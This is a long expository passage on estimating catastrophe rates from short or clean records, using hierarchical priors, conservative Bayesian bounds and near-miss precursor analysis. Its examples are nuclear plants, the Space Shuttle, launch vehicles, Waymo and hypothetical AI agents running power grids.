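The three forecasters in the power-grid example started from the same base rate but put the chance of a blackout anywhere from 5% to 31%, because they disagreed about how much blackout rates vary between similar systems. Where a family of technologies has enough records, a forecaster can use a hierarchical model to estimate that variation instead of assuming it. In this model, each system has its own accident rate, and its record is a noisy sample of that rate. The rates come from a common distribution, here a gamma distribution with mean m and shape a. The forecaster estimates m and a from the related systems' records and uses the resulting distribution as the prior for the new system's rate.

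Reactor engineers call this a two-stage model. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, reviewed the version behind ZEDB, a German database of failures at nuclear plants. One of their test sets covers twelve plants with 24,000 hours of observation each. Five plants had no failures and one had seven. The twelve plants had 18 failures in total, an average of 1.5 each.

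Without pooling, each plant's rate would come from its own record, and the five clean plants would get a rate of zero. With full pooling, all twelve plants would get the same rate, 1.5 failures per 24,000 hours. Partial pooling gives rates between these, and the data determine how far each plant's rate moves toward the average. If every plant had the same true rate, chance alone would give the failure counts a variance of about 1.5, equal to their mean. The actual variance is 4.1, so the remaining 2.6 or so estimates the variance of the true rates. The prior's shape parameter is the square of the mean divided by 2.6, or 0.87.

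| Method | Estimate for a clean plant (failures per 24,000 hours) | Estimate for the plant with seven failures |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0 | 7 |
| Full pooling | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Partial pooling | 0.55 | 5.0 |

Partial pooling reduces the average error, but it makes some estimates worse. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, estimated failure rates for five kinds of component at American reactors from the records for 1998 to 2000, then compared the estimates with the records for 2001 to 2015. The best methods sometimes had about half the error of estimates based only on each plant's own record. Full pooling did almost as well as partial pooling, even though a statistical test had shown that the plants' rates really differed. This was presumably because three years of data were too few to show which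 plants were worse.

For motor-driven pumps, partial pooling did worse than the plant's own record at 33 of 99 plants. Over all five components, it did worse in 75 of 218 cases. It can do especially badly at plants with unusually high failure rates, because it pulls their estimates towards those of the safer majority. Pooling would likewise underestimate the risk from an AI system much more dangerous than its relatives, and a short clean record would do little to reveal the error.

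### How the shape controls the update

In a gamma prior with mean m and shape a, the prior exposure b is a/m. Putting that into the posterior mean after a clean record, a/(b + T), gives

a/(a/m + T) = m/(1 + mT/a).

The quantity mT is the number of catastrophes the forecaster expected during the record. The clean record therefore reduces the estimate by a factor that depends only on how many catastrophes were due and on how alike the related systems are. (In credibility terms, Z is mT/(mT + a).)

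A catastrophe at the end of the record multiplies the mean by (a + 1)/a, as in the Three Mile Island example. The table shows both effects. Its second column gives the share of the family's total risk that comes from the most dangerous tenth of its members, which is easier to judge than the shape.

| Shape (a) | Share of risk from the most dangerous tenth | Mean after a clean record with mT = 0.1 | Mean after a clean record with mT = 1 | Jump after the first catastrophe |
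|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.91m | 0.50m | ×2 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.83m | 0.33m | ×3 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.50m | 0.09m | ×11 |

With a shape of 0.1, a few very dangerous systems carry most of the family's risk, so even a short clean record lowers a system's estimated risk considerably. A first catastrophe raises the estimate sharply, because the system is then probably one of the dangerous few. With a shape of 1, the systems are more alike, and a clean record or a catastrophe changes the estimate less.

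If exactly one catastrophe was expected and exactly one happened, the mean returns to m whatever the shape. The Space Shuttle's record is very close to this case.

### The Shuttle's 24 clean flights

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, because a seal in one of its two solid-fuel rocket boosters failed. The previous 24 flights had all brought their crews home. Solid rockets had a much longer record by then. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the accident, cites a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* also uses 1 in 50 per booster, or about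 1 in 25 for a vehicle with two.

With a base rate of 1 in 25, a forecaster would have expected 0.96 booster failures in 24 flights. Flights are yes-or-no trials, but the formula still holds if a is the number of pseudo-failures in the prior.

| Shape (a) | Chance of booster failure per flight, before any flights | After 24 clean flights | After *Challenger* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 25 |
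| 1 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 25 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 265 | 1 in 25 |

On the morning of the launch, the forecaster in the bottom row would have estimated the risk at about a tenth of the top-row forecaster's figure. After the accident their estimates agreed again, because one failure in 25 flights matched the base rate.

Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The engineers' figure is within the table's range. To start from a failure rate of 1 in 25 and reach the managers' figure after 24 clean flights, a forecaster would need a prior with a shape parameter of about 0.00024. This means believing that 4% of booster designs fail on every flight and the other 96% practically never fail. But rockets that had already flown successfully many times still failed on about one flight in 50.

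The clean record couldn't have settled the disagreement either. It had a 99.98% chance of occurring if the managers were right and a 79% chance if the engineers were, so it favoured the managers by only 1.3 to 1.

The managers rejected the history of solid rockets as a reference class and hadn't updated from it at all. Feynman quotes a document in which NASA set aside the figures for unmanned rockets on the ground that a crewed vehicle must have a chance of success "very close to 1.0." Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes an earlier study for a mission that would carry plutonium. The study found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers objected that NASA's assumption had no quantitative justification.

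It was reasonable to ask whether the Shuttle's boosters were exchangeable with earlier ones, and the National Research Council examined this joint by joint. The Shuttle's joints resembled those of the Titan III rocket, but they had a second sealing ring, which suggested a lower risk, and a different arrangement of insulation, which suggested a higher one. A forecaster can move m up or down for such differences before updating, but neither was the kind of evidence that could justify lowering m by a factor of a thousand or more.

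Later analysis suggests that NASA had been lucky. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports a NASA estimate, made with thirty years of hindsight, that the risk of losing the crew on the first Shuttle flight, from all causes, was 1 in 12. If the risk had stayed at that level, NASA would have had only a 12% chance of 24 clean flights. The estimate may be too high, since the people who made it knew how both Shuttle accidents had happened. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

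### Early-life failure

The update formula assumes that each system's rate stays constant, but new rockets usually start out dangerous and become safer. Benjamin and colleagues compared the Shuttle with three launcher families, the American Atlas and Delta and the Soviet Molniya/Soyuz. In each, the chance of losing the vehicle halved in about 40 flights. They argue that the pace was similar because engineers in every programme removed each hidden flaw as soon as a flight exposed it. Delta started with an advantage because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of its predecessor, Thor, which failed in five of ten launches in its first year.

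A base rate from mature systems is too low for a new one. Wagenblast (2024), in *Statistical Reliability Estimation of Space Launch Vehicles*, found an average annual success rate of 95% over 1,873 launches between 2000 and 2023, so about one launch in 20 failed. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, studied the first two flights of new American models from developers who already had at least five successful launches. Of those 151 flights, 15 failed, or about one in ten.

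Cross and Vesely then estimated the chance of failure for a hypothetical launcher with more engines than average. It was 13.4% on the first flight, 7.0% after one clean flight, 2.4% after five and 1.3% after ten. These numbers closely follow m/(1 + mT/a) with a shape of about 0.15, which gives the prior about as much weight as one flight. With a shape of 1, the risk after ten clean flights would have been 5.7%. A shape of 0.15 also implies that a launcher that failed on its first flight would have a 55% chance of failing on its second, which a forecaster could check against the record before trusting the 1.3%.

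They attribute the decline to engineers finding and correcting defects. But the formula would produce the same decline if no rocket ever improved, because it gives the average rate among systems that are still clean, and the worst systems drop out of that group first. The two explanations lead to different forecasts after a redesign. Improvements to the rocket may carry over to the new version, but if the forecaster has only learned that the old design was a good one, the new version needs a record of its own.

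There is good evidence that clean flights did not make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found no appreciable improvement during the first 25 flights, because nobody was dealing with the main sources of risk. The risk fell in steps, after accidents had made those sources obvious. Benjamin and colleagues put the reduction at about 40% after *Challenger* and 35% after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Between the accidents, the risk rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter. A forecaster watching the clean flights after that change would have lowered the estimate even though the true risk had risen.

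Risk models built before a system has flown much also tend to miss its early problems. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before *Challenger*, the Shuttle's total risk was about five times what a detailed model could have identified at the time. They put the ratio at the start of a programme at about ten for Molniya/Soyuz, which Soviet engineers built in a great hurry, three for Atlas and one for Delta. For a new technology built under heavy time pressure, by an organisation that gives cost or schedule at least as much weight as safety, they suggest adding four times the known risk. They would drop the addition only after at least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system and signs that the risk had levelled off. Most of their data come from spaceflight, so the multiples are a rough guide at best for AI, but a race between AI developers fits those conditions better than Delta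 does.

Cross and Vesely count a launcher as new if it has a significant modification, such as a different engine, but they give credit for parts that have flown before. In their example, familiar solid motors and upper-stage engines get credit for five flights, while new software and a new first-stage engine get none, and the estimated risk falls from 13.4% to about 9%. A forecaster could treat a new AI model inside an old monitoring system in the same way. The monitoring would get credit for its past record, but only for dangers that it can still detect in the new model.

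### Too few relatives to learn from

The estimate of the shape can depend on a single system. Without the plant that had seven failures, the other eleven German plants have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.2. Chance accounts for all but 0.2 of that variance, so the shape rises from 0.87 to 5. Removing the worst plant raises the estimate for a clean plant from 0.55 to 0.83 failures per 24,000 hours, because the remaining plants look so alike that a clean record seems more likely to be luck.

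Estimating the prior is harder for catastrophes because they are rare. We can distinguish a small shape from a large one mostly by whether accidents recur in the same systems. Suppose twenty technologies each had 0.1 expected catastrophes on their records, or about two in all. The chance that at least one technology had more than one catastrophe is 15% with a shape of 1 and 34% with a shape of 0.1. Finding no repeat would favour the larger shape by only 1.3 to 1. If none of the technologies has had a catastrophe, we cannot estimate either m or a from their records.

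Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003) point out in *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution* that Finnish engineer Jussi Vaurio's shortcut, which fits m and a directly to the observed rates, doesn't work if no plant has had a failure or if there are only two plants. It also uses a plant's own record twice, first to estimate the prior and then to update it. In their examples where five plants had failures and the sixth had none, the shortcut gave the sixth plant about half the rate that their two-stage model did.

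A full two-stage model avoids these breakdowns by putting a prior, called a hyperprior, on m and a. But with few related systems, the hyperprior can determine the answer. The German review by Bunea, Charitos and colleagues includes a set of three plants with one failure between them. The median estimate for one plant ranged from 0.33 to 2.6 failures per 10,000 hours, a factor of eight, depending on the hyperprior and on whether the model used a gamma or a lognormal distribution for the rates. For the twelve plants with 18 failures, the range was a factor of 1.6.

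Longer records don't remove the hyperprior's influence, because even if the forecaster knew every plant's rate exactly, ten plants would supply only ten rates from which to learn the common distribution. With the gamma curve, a wide range of combinations of its two parameters also fits the data about equally well, so the analyst has to cut the range off somewhere. Earlier work cited in the review found that the choice of cut-off could change the median or the upper limit by a factor of five. The review therefore favors the lognormal curve, although even that showed no clear peak for the three plants.

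A system's own record can make the prior irrelevant, but only when it is very long compared with the time between accidents. Bunea, Cooke and colleagues give an invented example of four plants with between 5 and 25 failures per 1,000 hours and a fifth with none. After 100 clean hours, including data from the other four plants raised the fifth plant's estimated rate from 4.1 to 4.8 failures per 1,000 hours. After 10,000 clean hours, the other plants' data made no difference, but by then the fifth plant would have had about 150 failures at the average rate of the others. Catastrophe forecasters usually have records too short for even one catastrophe to be expected.

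Quigley, Bedford and Walls (2007) suggest pooling data across different hazards when an event has never occurred. Someone forecasting AI risk could learn the shape of the prior from more common failures, such as data leaks or outages, and assume that the same shape holds for catastrophes. That assumption may be wrong, since a developer that is good at preventing outages may be no better than others at preventing misuse.

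If the forecaster has only a mean, *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) describes a prior that keeps that mean and is otherwise as vague as possible. For an accident rate, this is a gamma prior with a shape of 0.5, so a clean record of length T lowers the mean from m to m/(1 + 2mT). The prior is a convenient default but has not been well tested. A version of it had one of the largest errors in the comparison by Gribok and colleagues, though the components they studied fail far more often than reactor cores melt down.

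The choice of shape may matter less for a short, clean record than these difficulties suggest. Suppose the base rate for an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and two years have passed without one. The estimate is then 0.98% a year with a shape of 1, 0.96% with a shape of 0.5 and 0.83% with a shape of 0.1. If a catastrophe had happened at the end of those two years, the estimates would be 2.0%, 2.9% and 9.2%. Forecasters should publish the shape along with the estimate, even when it has barely affected the result, so that readers know how much the forecast would rise after a first catastrophe.

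## Bounds when only part of the prior can be defended

Every method so far needs a complete prior, even when the evidence supports only one or two facts about it. Researchers in software safety, working on systems such as nuclear reactor protection, developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only what they can argue for, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. They then find the prior consistent with that statement that gives the lowest confidence in the system's safety after updating on the record, and report that confidence as a lower bound.

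Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that a prior distribution chosen for mathematical convenience adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when the record is clean. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that clean records are common partly because engineers redesign a robot after a catastrophe and start a new record.

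### The least favourable prior

Let q be the prior probability that the rate is at most some very small value e, and let p be the target, a higher rate that the assessor would accept. The assessor does not specify how the probability is spread on either side of e, so the worst case is taken over every possible spread.

- The share q, below e, counts in the system's favour. A clean record supports it least if all of it sits at e, where the chance of a clean record is exp(−eT).
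- The share 1 − q counts against the system only where it lies above p. A clean record does least to rule it out if all of it sits just above p, where the chance of a clean record is practically exp(−pT).

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible confidence after clean exposure T:

confidence that the rate is at most p = q exp(−eT) / (q exp(−eT) + (1 − q) exp(−pT)).

The clean record multiplies the odds that the system meets the target by exp((p − e)T). In the table, e is a hundredth of p.

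| Prior confidence that the rate is at most e (q) | Confidence in the target when pT = 1 | Confidence in the target when pT = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 99.4% |

The middle row reaches the 95% that people often read into the rule of three, but only if the assessor starts with even odds that the system is far better than the target.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and at that rate the chance of a record without a death falls to 5% after 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suppose instead that a company has tried to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If the company is 90% sure before road testing that it has succeeded, 69 million miles without a death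 give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If it is 10% sure, it needs 476 million. The formula above gives both figures, and for q = 0.5 it gives 273 million, close to RAND's 275 million.

No amount of testing can support a claim that the rate is below e, because when p equals e the exponent is zero and the odds never change. With q = 0.9, the method requires more miles than RAND's whenever the target is less than about a third higher than e. All these distances assume that the miles are independent trials, and correlated failures would violate that assumption.

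### Where q comes from

Software doesn't wear out, so a program with no fault that matters for its job will never cause a catastrophe. An assessor can therefore argue that a system is probably free of such faults and use that probability as q. To estimate it, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and starting with the share that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. The assessor lowers that share to allow for doubts about the data, and can raise it after failure-free simulations. The paper keeps e slightly above zero because no history can distinguish a faultless program from one whose faults almost never cause harm.

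For a driverless car, they would base q on a separate safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify a simple device in ways that don't work for machine-learning software. The same approach might work for an AI agent if a simple physical safeguard stood between it and the catastrophe, such as a valve it cannot open. Most general-purpose agents have no such safeguard. The history used to support q is also a reference class, with the same difficulties as any other.

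If q is the chance that the rate is exactly zero, the assessor can also limit the risk in the coming period without knowing anything about the rate of a faulty system. A faulty system with a very high rate would already have failed, and one with a very low rate would probably get through the next period too, so the worst rate lies in between. Let u be the chance that a faulty system has a clean record so far. If the coming period is as long as the record, the system has the same chance u of getting through that as well, and the chance of a catastrophe is

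(1 − q) × u × (1 − u) / (q + (1 − q) × u).

The largest value this can take over all u is (1 − √q)/(1 + √q). The table gives the limit for other lengths, next to the rule of succession formula t/(T + t).

| Coming period compared with the record | Highest risk if q = 0.5 | Highest risk if q = 0.9 | t/(T + t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as long | 2.6% | 0.4% | 9% |
| Equally long | 17% | 2.6% | 50% |
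| Ten times as long | 40% | 7.3% | 91% |

The growing AI service from the second section had a clean record of 4 million hours of work before its third year, when it worked 9 million more. The rule of succession put the chance of a catastrophe that year at 69%. The limit here is 26% with q = 0.5 and 4.3% with q = 0.9. The improvement comes entirely from q, so a forecaster who cannot justify a substantial q for a general-purpose agent gains almost nothing from the method.

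### New versions and larger stages

A safety record usually covers a version that engineers have since replaced. Waymo's safety statistics pool all its software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few to analyse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues account for version changes with a joint prior on the failure rates before and after a change.

Suppose an assessor is 96% sure that the old version meets the target and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case the two doubts never overlap, so they add up to 14%, and the assessor can be at least 86% sure that the new version meets the target. The 90% has to take the old version's clean record into account. A long clean record suggests that the old version was very good, which makes it less likely that the new one is at least as good.

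Bishop and colleagues use the method to plan a staged deployment, an approach they call confidence bootstrapping. As Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe it in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, the operator calculates a lower bound on the chance of completing a limited future period without a failure. Early stages are small to limit the risk, and each stage completed without a failure improves the bound for the next.

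The limits in the table above show how fast such a plan could go. If q is 0.9 and the operator accepts at most a 1% chance of catastrophe in any stage, each stage after the first can increase total exposure by about 29%, so a tenfold increase takes nine clean stages. The first stage has no earlier record, so its worst-case risk is 10% however short it is. The operator has to make that stage safe by other means, such as close human supervision.

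The calculation also assumes that each stage contains more of the same kind of use. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, mostly on surface streets, and later added freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported in November that the state had halted the freeway stage. Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets are weak evidence about how safely the cars handle construction zones on freeways.

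A system can also leave its stage by accident. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a routing error in October 2025 that sent a Waymo not yet qualified for freeways onto a highway, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, and the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes without such contact.

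### Waymo and the 275 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 4 million short of RAND's figure, which is for miles without a death. But by then at least two people had died in crashes involving empty Waymo cars. In January 2025, according to the website Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped cars in San Francisco, including a Waymo at a red light, and killed a man. In September 2025, Boing Boing (2025) reported, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another car then ran over the motorcyclist and drove off.

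A third death followed in August 2026, when an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 mph. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the police blamed nobody.

The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes every death, whoever was at fault, so the comparison should not leave out the three Waymo deaths just because other vehicles started each collision. If the first two count, showing at 95% confidence that Waymo matches human drivers takes about 578 million miles instead of 275 million. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had two deaths or fewer over Waymo's distance 43% of the time. If crashes the driver didn't cause are left out, they have to be left out of the human rate too. If that cut the human rate in half, the distance needed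 with no deaths would double to 550 million miles.

The benchmark is also unfair to Waymo because it counts each death once, while a fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars was in. Waymo notes that the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo says it has too few miles to test its effect on deaths, but its evidence on serious injuries is much stronger.

The insurers' study that found a 68% reduction in crashes shows how much judgement goes into such records. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers discarded hundreds of duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes. They judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes, across all companies, were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have told the police. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of those. Their crash rate was 76% below the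 human rate in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its miles. IIHS's president said current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Salako and Muhammad (August 2026) study what happens when a log records failures but not their type. They conclude that an assessor can use such a log cautiously and still end up dangerously optimistic. As an invented example, suppose a car's safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and that there are two equally common kinds of monitor. Over 50,000 decisions, each kind misses two dangers on average, but the good kind raises one false alarm and the bad kind raises eight.

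The log contains four failures in 50,000 decisions. A cautious assessor assumes that all four were missed dangers, the more serious kind of failure. That leaves no false alarms, so the chance that the monitor is the good kind is 99.9%. If two of the four were false alarms, the chance is 94%, and if all four were, it is 21%. False alarms can hurt people too. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, for example by stopping in the wrong place.

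### Is the worst case too pessimistic to use?

Nobody actually holds the least favourable prior. It puts all the doubt just above whatever target the assessor picked, so its shape changes whenever the target does. It can also give absurd results after even a single failure. After Waymo's record of no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the company that was 90% sure its cars were 100 times safer than people would be 99.4% confident that they at least match human drivers. If that record contained one death, its confidence would fall to about 1 in 63,000.

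The fall happens because Zhao and colleagues also assume a floor of one death per million billion miles, for causes such as burst tyres that no software can prevent. Once there has been a death, the least favourable prior moves the 90% down to that floor, where a death is almost impossible. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so one death is mild evidence that the cars are safer. A forecaster with an ordinary gamma prior (shape 1, mean equal to the human rate) would be 91% sure after the one death that the cars were safer than people. Raising the floor to a tenth of e would lift the worst-case figure to 15%, which is still far too low, so the assessor would have to defend more of the prior to get a usable answer.

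A prior that is conservative for one question can be optimistic for another. With q = 0.5 and a target of 3/T, the prior least favourable to meeting the target leaves an expected rate of about 0.14/T after the clean record. Another prior with the same q, but with the remaining probability at a lower rate, leaves an expected rate of 0.28/T. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn assessors about this.

Waiting for worst-case assurance can also cause harm. Waymo cites a later RAND study which found that deploying self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting until they are much safer. By that reasoning, keeping Waymo's cars off the road until the lower bound was high enough would have allowed some of the 55 serious crashes that the company says it avoided.

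These objections rule out using the lower bound as a forecast, and Winkler and his colleagues' preference for candour over caution also counts against it. The objections matter less when someone has to decide whether to allow the next stage of a deployment and a mistake could not be undone. If the stage is acceptable even under the least favourable prior, people don't need to agree on the undefended parts of the prior. If it is acceptable only under the developer's own prior, the regulator knows which assumptions to ask about. For example, a developer who reports 99% confidence when the defended facts support only 73% should have to explain the 26-point difference.

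## Using near misses as evidence

The methods so far use only the fact that no catastrophe happened. Most systems' records also contain near misses, or precursors, which are events that could have become catastrophes if something more had failed. Precursors are far more common than catastrophes, so even a short record can show how often they occur.

In *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred*, Gelman recommends this approach. He and two colleagues had studied the chance that a single vote decides a US presidential election. After fifty elections without a tie, Laplace's rule would give a 1 in 52 chance of a tie in the next one, but Gelman doesn't trust the rule. He would rather use data to estimate how often a state comes within 10,000 votes of a tie, then use a model to estimate the chance of an exact tie from that.

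For accidents, the forecaster gives each precursor a conditional probability, the chance that it would have gone on to become the catastrophe. Adding these up and dividing by the exposure gives

catastrophe rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T.

Take the AI agents that ran 40 power grids for 60 grid-years without a major blackout. Suppose a blackout needs an agent to issue an unsafe command, the automatic protection to let it through, and the operator on duty to miss it. The log contains 30 unsafe commands, of which the protection blocked 27 and operators reversed the other three.

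Agents therefore issue 0.5 unsafe commands per grid-year, and the protection fails 10% of the time. No operator has failed yet, but there have been only three trials, so estimating the operators' failure rate is another zero-numerator problem. Laplace's rule gives a failure chance of 1 in 5, which makes the blackout rate 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one per 100 grid-years. If drills had shown that operators miss one such command in 100, the rate would be one per 2,000 grid-years.

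Adding up the risk event by event takes more care, because it can count the same failures twice. Each of the three commands that got through had a 0.2 chance of causing a blackout, which gives 0.6 expected blackouts. Each of the 27 blocked commands had a chance of 0.1 × 0.2, which adds another 0.54. The total of 1.14 over 60 grid-years is a rate of 1.9 per 100 grid-years, nearly twice the previous answer, because the three protection failures count once as events and again in the 10% failure rate. The largest precursor study of nuclear reactors had the same problem.

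### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

In 1978 a committee under H. W. Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study and recommended applying the study's methods to real mishaps. The NRC ordered this analysis on 7 June 1979, ten weeks after the Three Mile Island accident.

American nuclear plants have to report equipment failures and unusual events to the NRC. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) describes how analysts screened about 19,400 of these reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. An event qualified if a safety function had failed completely, if more than one had weakened, or if an unusual event, such as a total loss of outside power, had required the safety systems to respond.

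The analysts scored each precursor with an event tree, which starts from a disturbance and splits at each safety function into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. They multiplied the probabilities along each path, then added the results for all paths that end in a damaged core to get the conditional probability of core damage. Where a function had worked, the analysts used its average failure rate across American reactors. Where it had failed, they used the chance that staff would not have restored it in time.

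Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), in the programme's second report, work through a plant that lost its outside power. They put the chance that staff would not restore it in time at 0.34. Almost all the risk came from two paths:

- The backup pumps that supply cooling water fail (0.00027), and the plant has no procedure for cooling the core another way. This path has a probability of 0.34 × 0.00027, or 0.000092.
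- The emergency generators fail (0.00036), and the backup pumps then fail too (0.12). This path has a probability of 0.34 × 0.00036 × 0.12, or 0.000015.

Together they give about 1 in 9,000. When a safety system was broken but nothing else had gone wrong, the analysts estimated the chance that a disturbance would have occurred before the repair. They scored a fault that disabled emergency power for 7.5 hours at about 7 in 10 million.

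Even the pumps' failure rate involved judgement. Cottrell and colleagues counted eight failures as 2.14 because staff could have fixed most of them quickly. They then divided 2.14 by an estimated 7,862 demands on the pumps. The Three Mile Island accident, in which closed valves blocked the pumps' flow, counted as 0.12 of a failure.

### Three events and their scores

The first report estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which the programme later revised to 2.3. Three events accounted for most of the total. At Three Mile Island, the reactor lost its main supply of cooling water and a relief valve stuck open. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, a fire burned through the cables that controlled the cooling systems. At Rancho Seco in California in 1978, a dropped light bulb cut the power to instruments, and the steam generators that carry heat away from the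 reactor boiled dry.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, rescored the main precursors and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. The table's figures come from *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), an NRC memo on the dispute. Each score is the fraction of a severe accident that the event counts as in a record of 432 reactor-years.

| Event | Programme's score | INPO's score |
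|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco | 0.25 | 0.00036 |
| Other precursors that began with a real disturbance | about 0.17 | about 0.02 |

INPO argued that the event trees left out equipment that could have helped and gave operators too little credit for improvising. It also wanted credit for repairs made since. Minogue replied that the factor of 30 apparently came from comparing only the events other than Three Mile Island. He found a factor of 4 to 7 in three like-for-like comparisons. INPO had also reduced Three Mile Island's value to 0.27 by spreading it over about 1,500 reactor-years worldwide, without looking for precursors in the additional years.

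In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) explain the hundredfold gap between the programme's and INPO's estimates for the Browns Ferry fire. The programme treated the high-pressure cooling as certainly lost, while INPO gave that a 5% chance. The programme put the chance of losing the ability to lower the reactor's pressure at 25%, against INPO's 6%, and the chance of losing the low-pressure pumps at 10%, against INPO's 1%. Each disagreement is modest for a probability nobody had measured, but multiplied together they produce a very large one. The estimates differed this much even though the fire was one of the best-documented events in the industry. Investigators knew, for example, that the water never fell below 1.2 metres above the fuel.

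The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety expected large differences to remain even if both groups used the same detailed event trees. Basin and colleagues, who worked for the contractor that had done much of the original study, thought the study's ranking of precursors was reasonable but its overall accident rate was only a rough indicator.

### An accident in its own forecast

The programme made its first estimate after the Three Mile Island accident and counted the accident in it. Basin and colleagues point out that scoring the accident as 1 guarantees a rate of at least one in 432 reactor-years, whatever the other reports contain. They suggest scoring only the early part of the accident as a precursor and assigning probabilities to the later failures, as for any other event. The preface to the first report asks whether anyone in early 1979 could have said that such an accident was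 due every 4 years or every 100.

Taking Three Mile Island out of both totals gives a rough test of both sets of scores. The programme's upper estimate falls from 4.5 to 2.2 per 1,000 reactor-years, and INPO's falls from 7.6 to about 1.4 per 10,000. At those rates, the chance of at least one accident in 432 reactor-years would have been 61% by the programme's estimate and 6% by INPO's. The accident is therefore evidence for the programme's scores over INPO's, but both groups scored the other events knowing it had happened, so neither figure is a true forecast.

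For 1980 and 1981, Cottrell and colleagues screened about 8,400 reports, found 58 precursors and estimated 1.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, a fourteenth of the earlier rate. Precursors were about as frequent as before but less serious. The researchers attributed the improvement to more reliable systems, new ways of cooling the core and fewer failures that set off others. Some of the improvement was probably real, but one accident in 432 reactor-years is a rate of 23 per 10,000, so much of the fall may reflect only that no core melted in those two years.

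The NRC also told licensing boards that changes already required should deal with about 85% of the risk (Purple, 1982, *Board Notification*). Minogue found that leaving out the three big events, assuming the repairs had worked, brought the precursor estimate roughly into line with the plant models' average of 3 per 10,000. But NRC staff had rejected the same reasoning when EPRI used it to drop the Kahl relays, and the three events had just shown that the models were missing some ways a plant could fail.

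Precursors are most useful for finding such gaps. Minogue considered the programme most reliable for identifying dangerous sequences and least reliable for estimating the overall accident rate, because each further step along an event tree relies more on extrapolation and less on observation. In the 1980–81 data, about 47% of the estimated risk for pressurised-water reactors, the most common American type, came from sequences that the standard event trees could not easily represent.

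### AI agents in 2026

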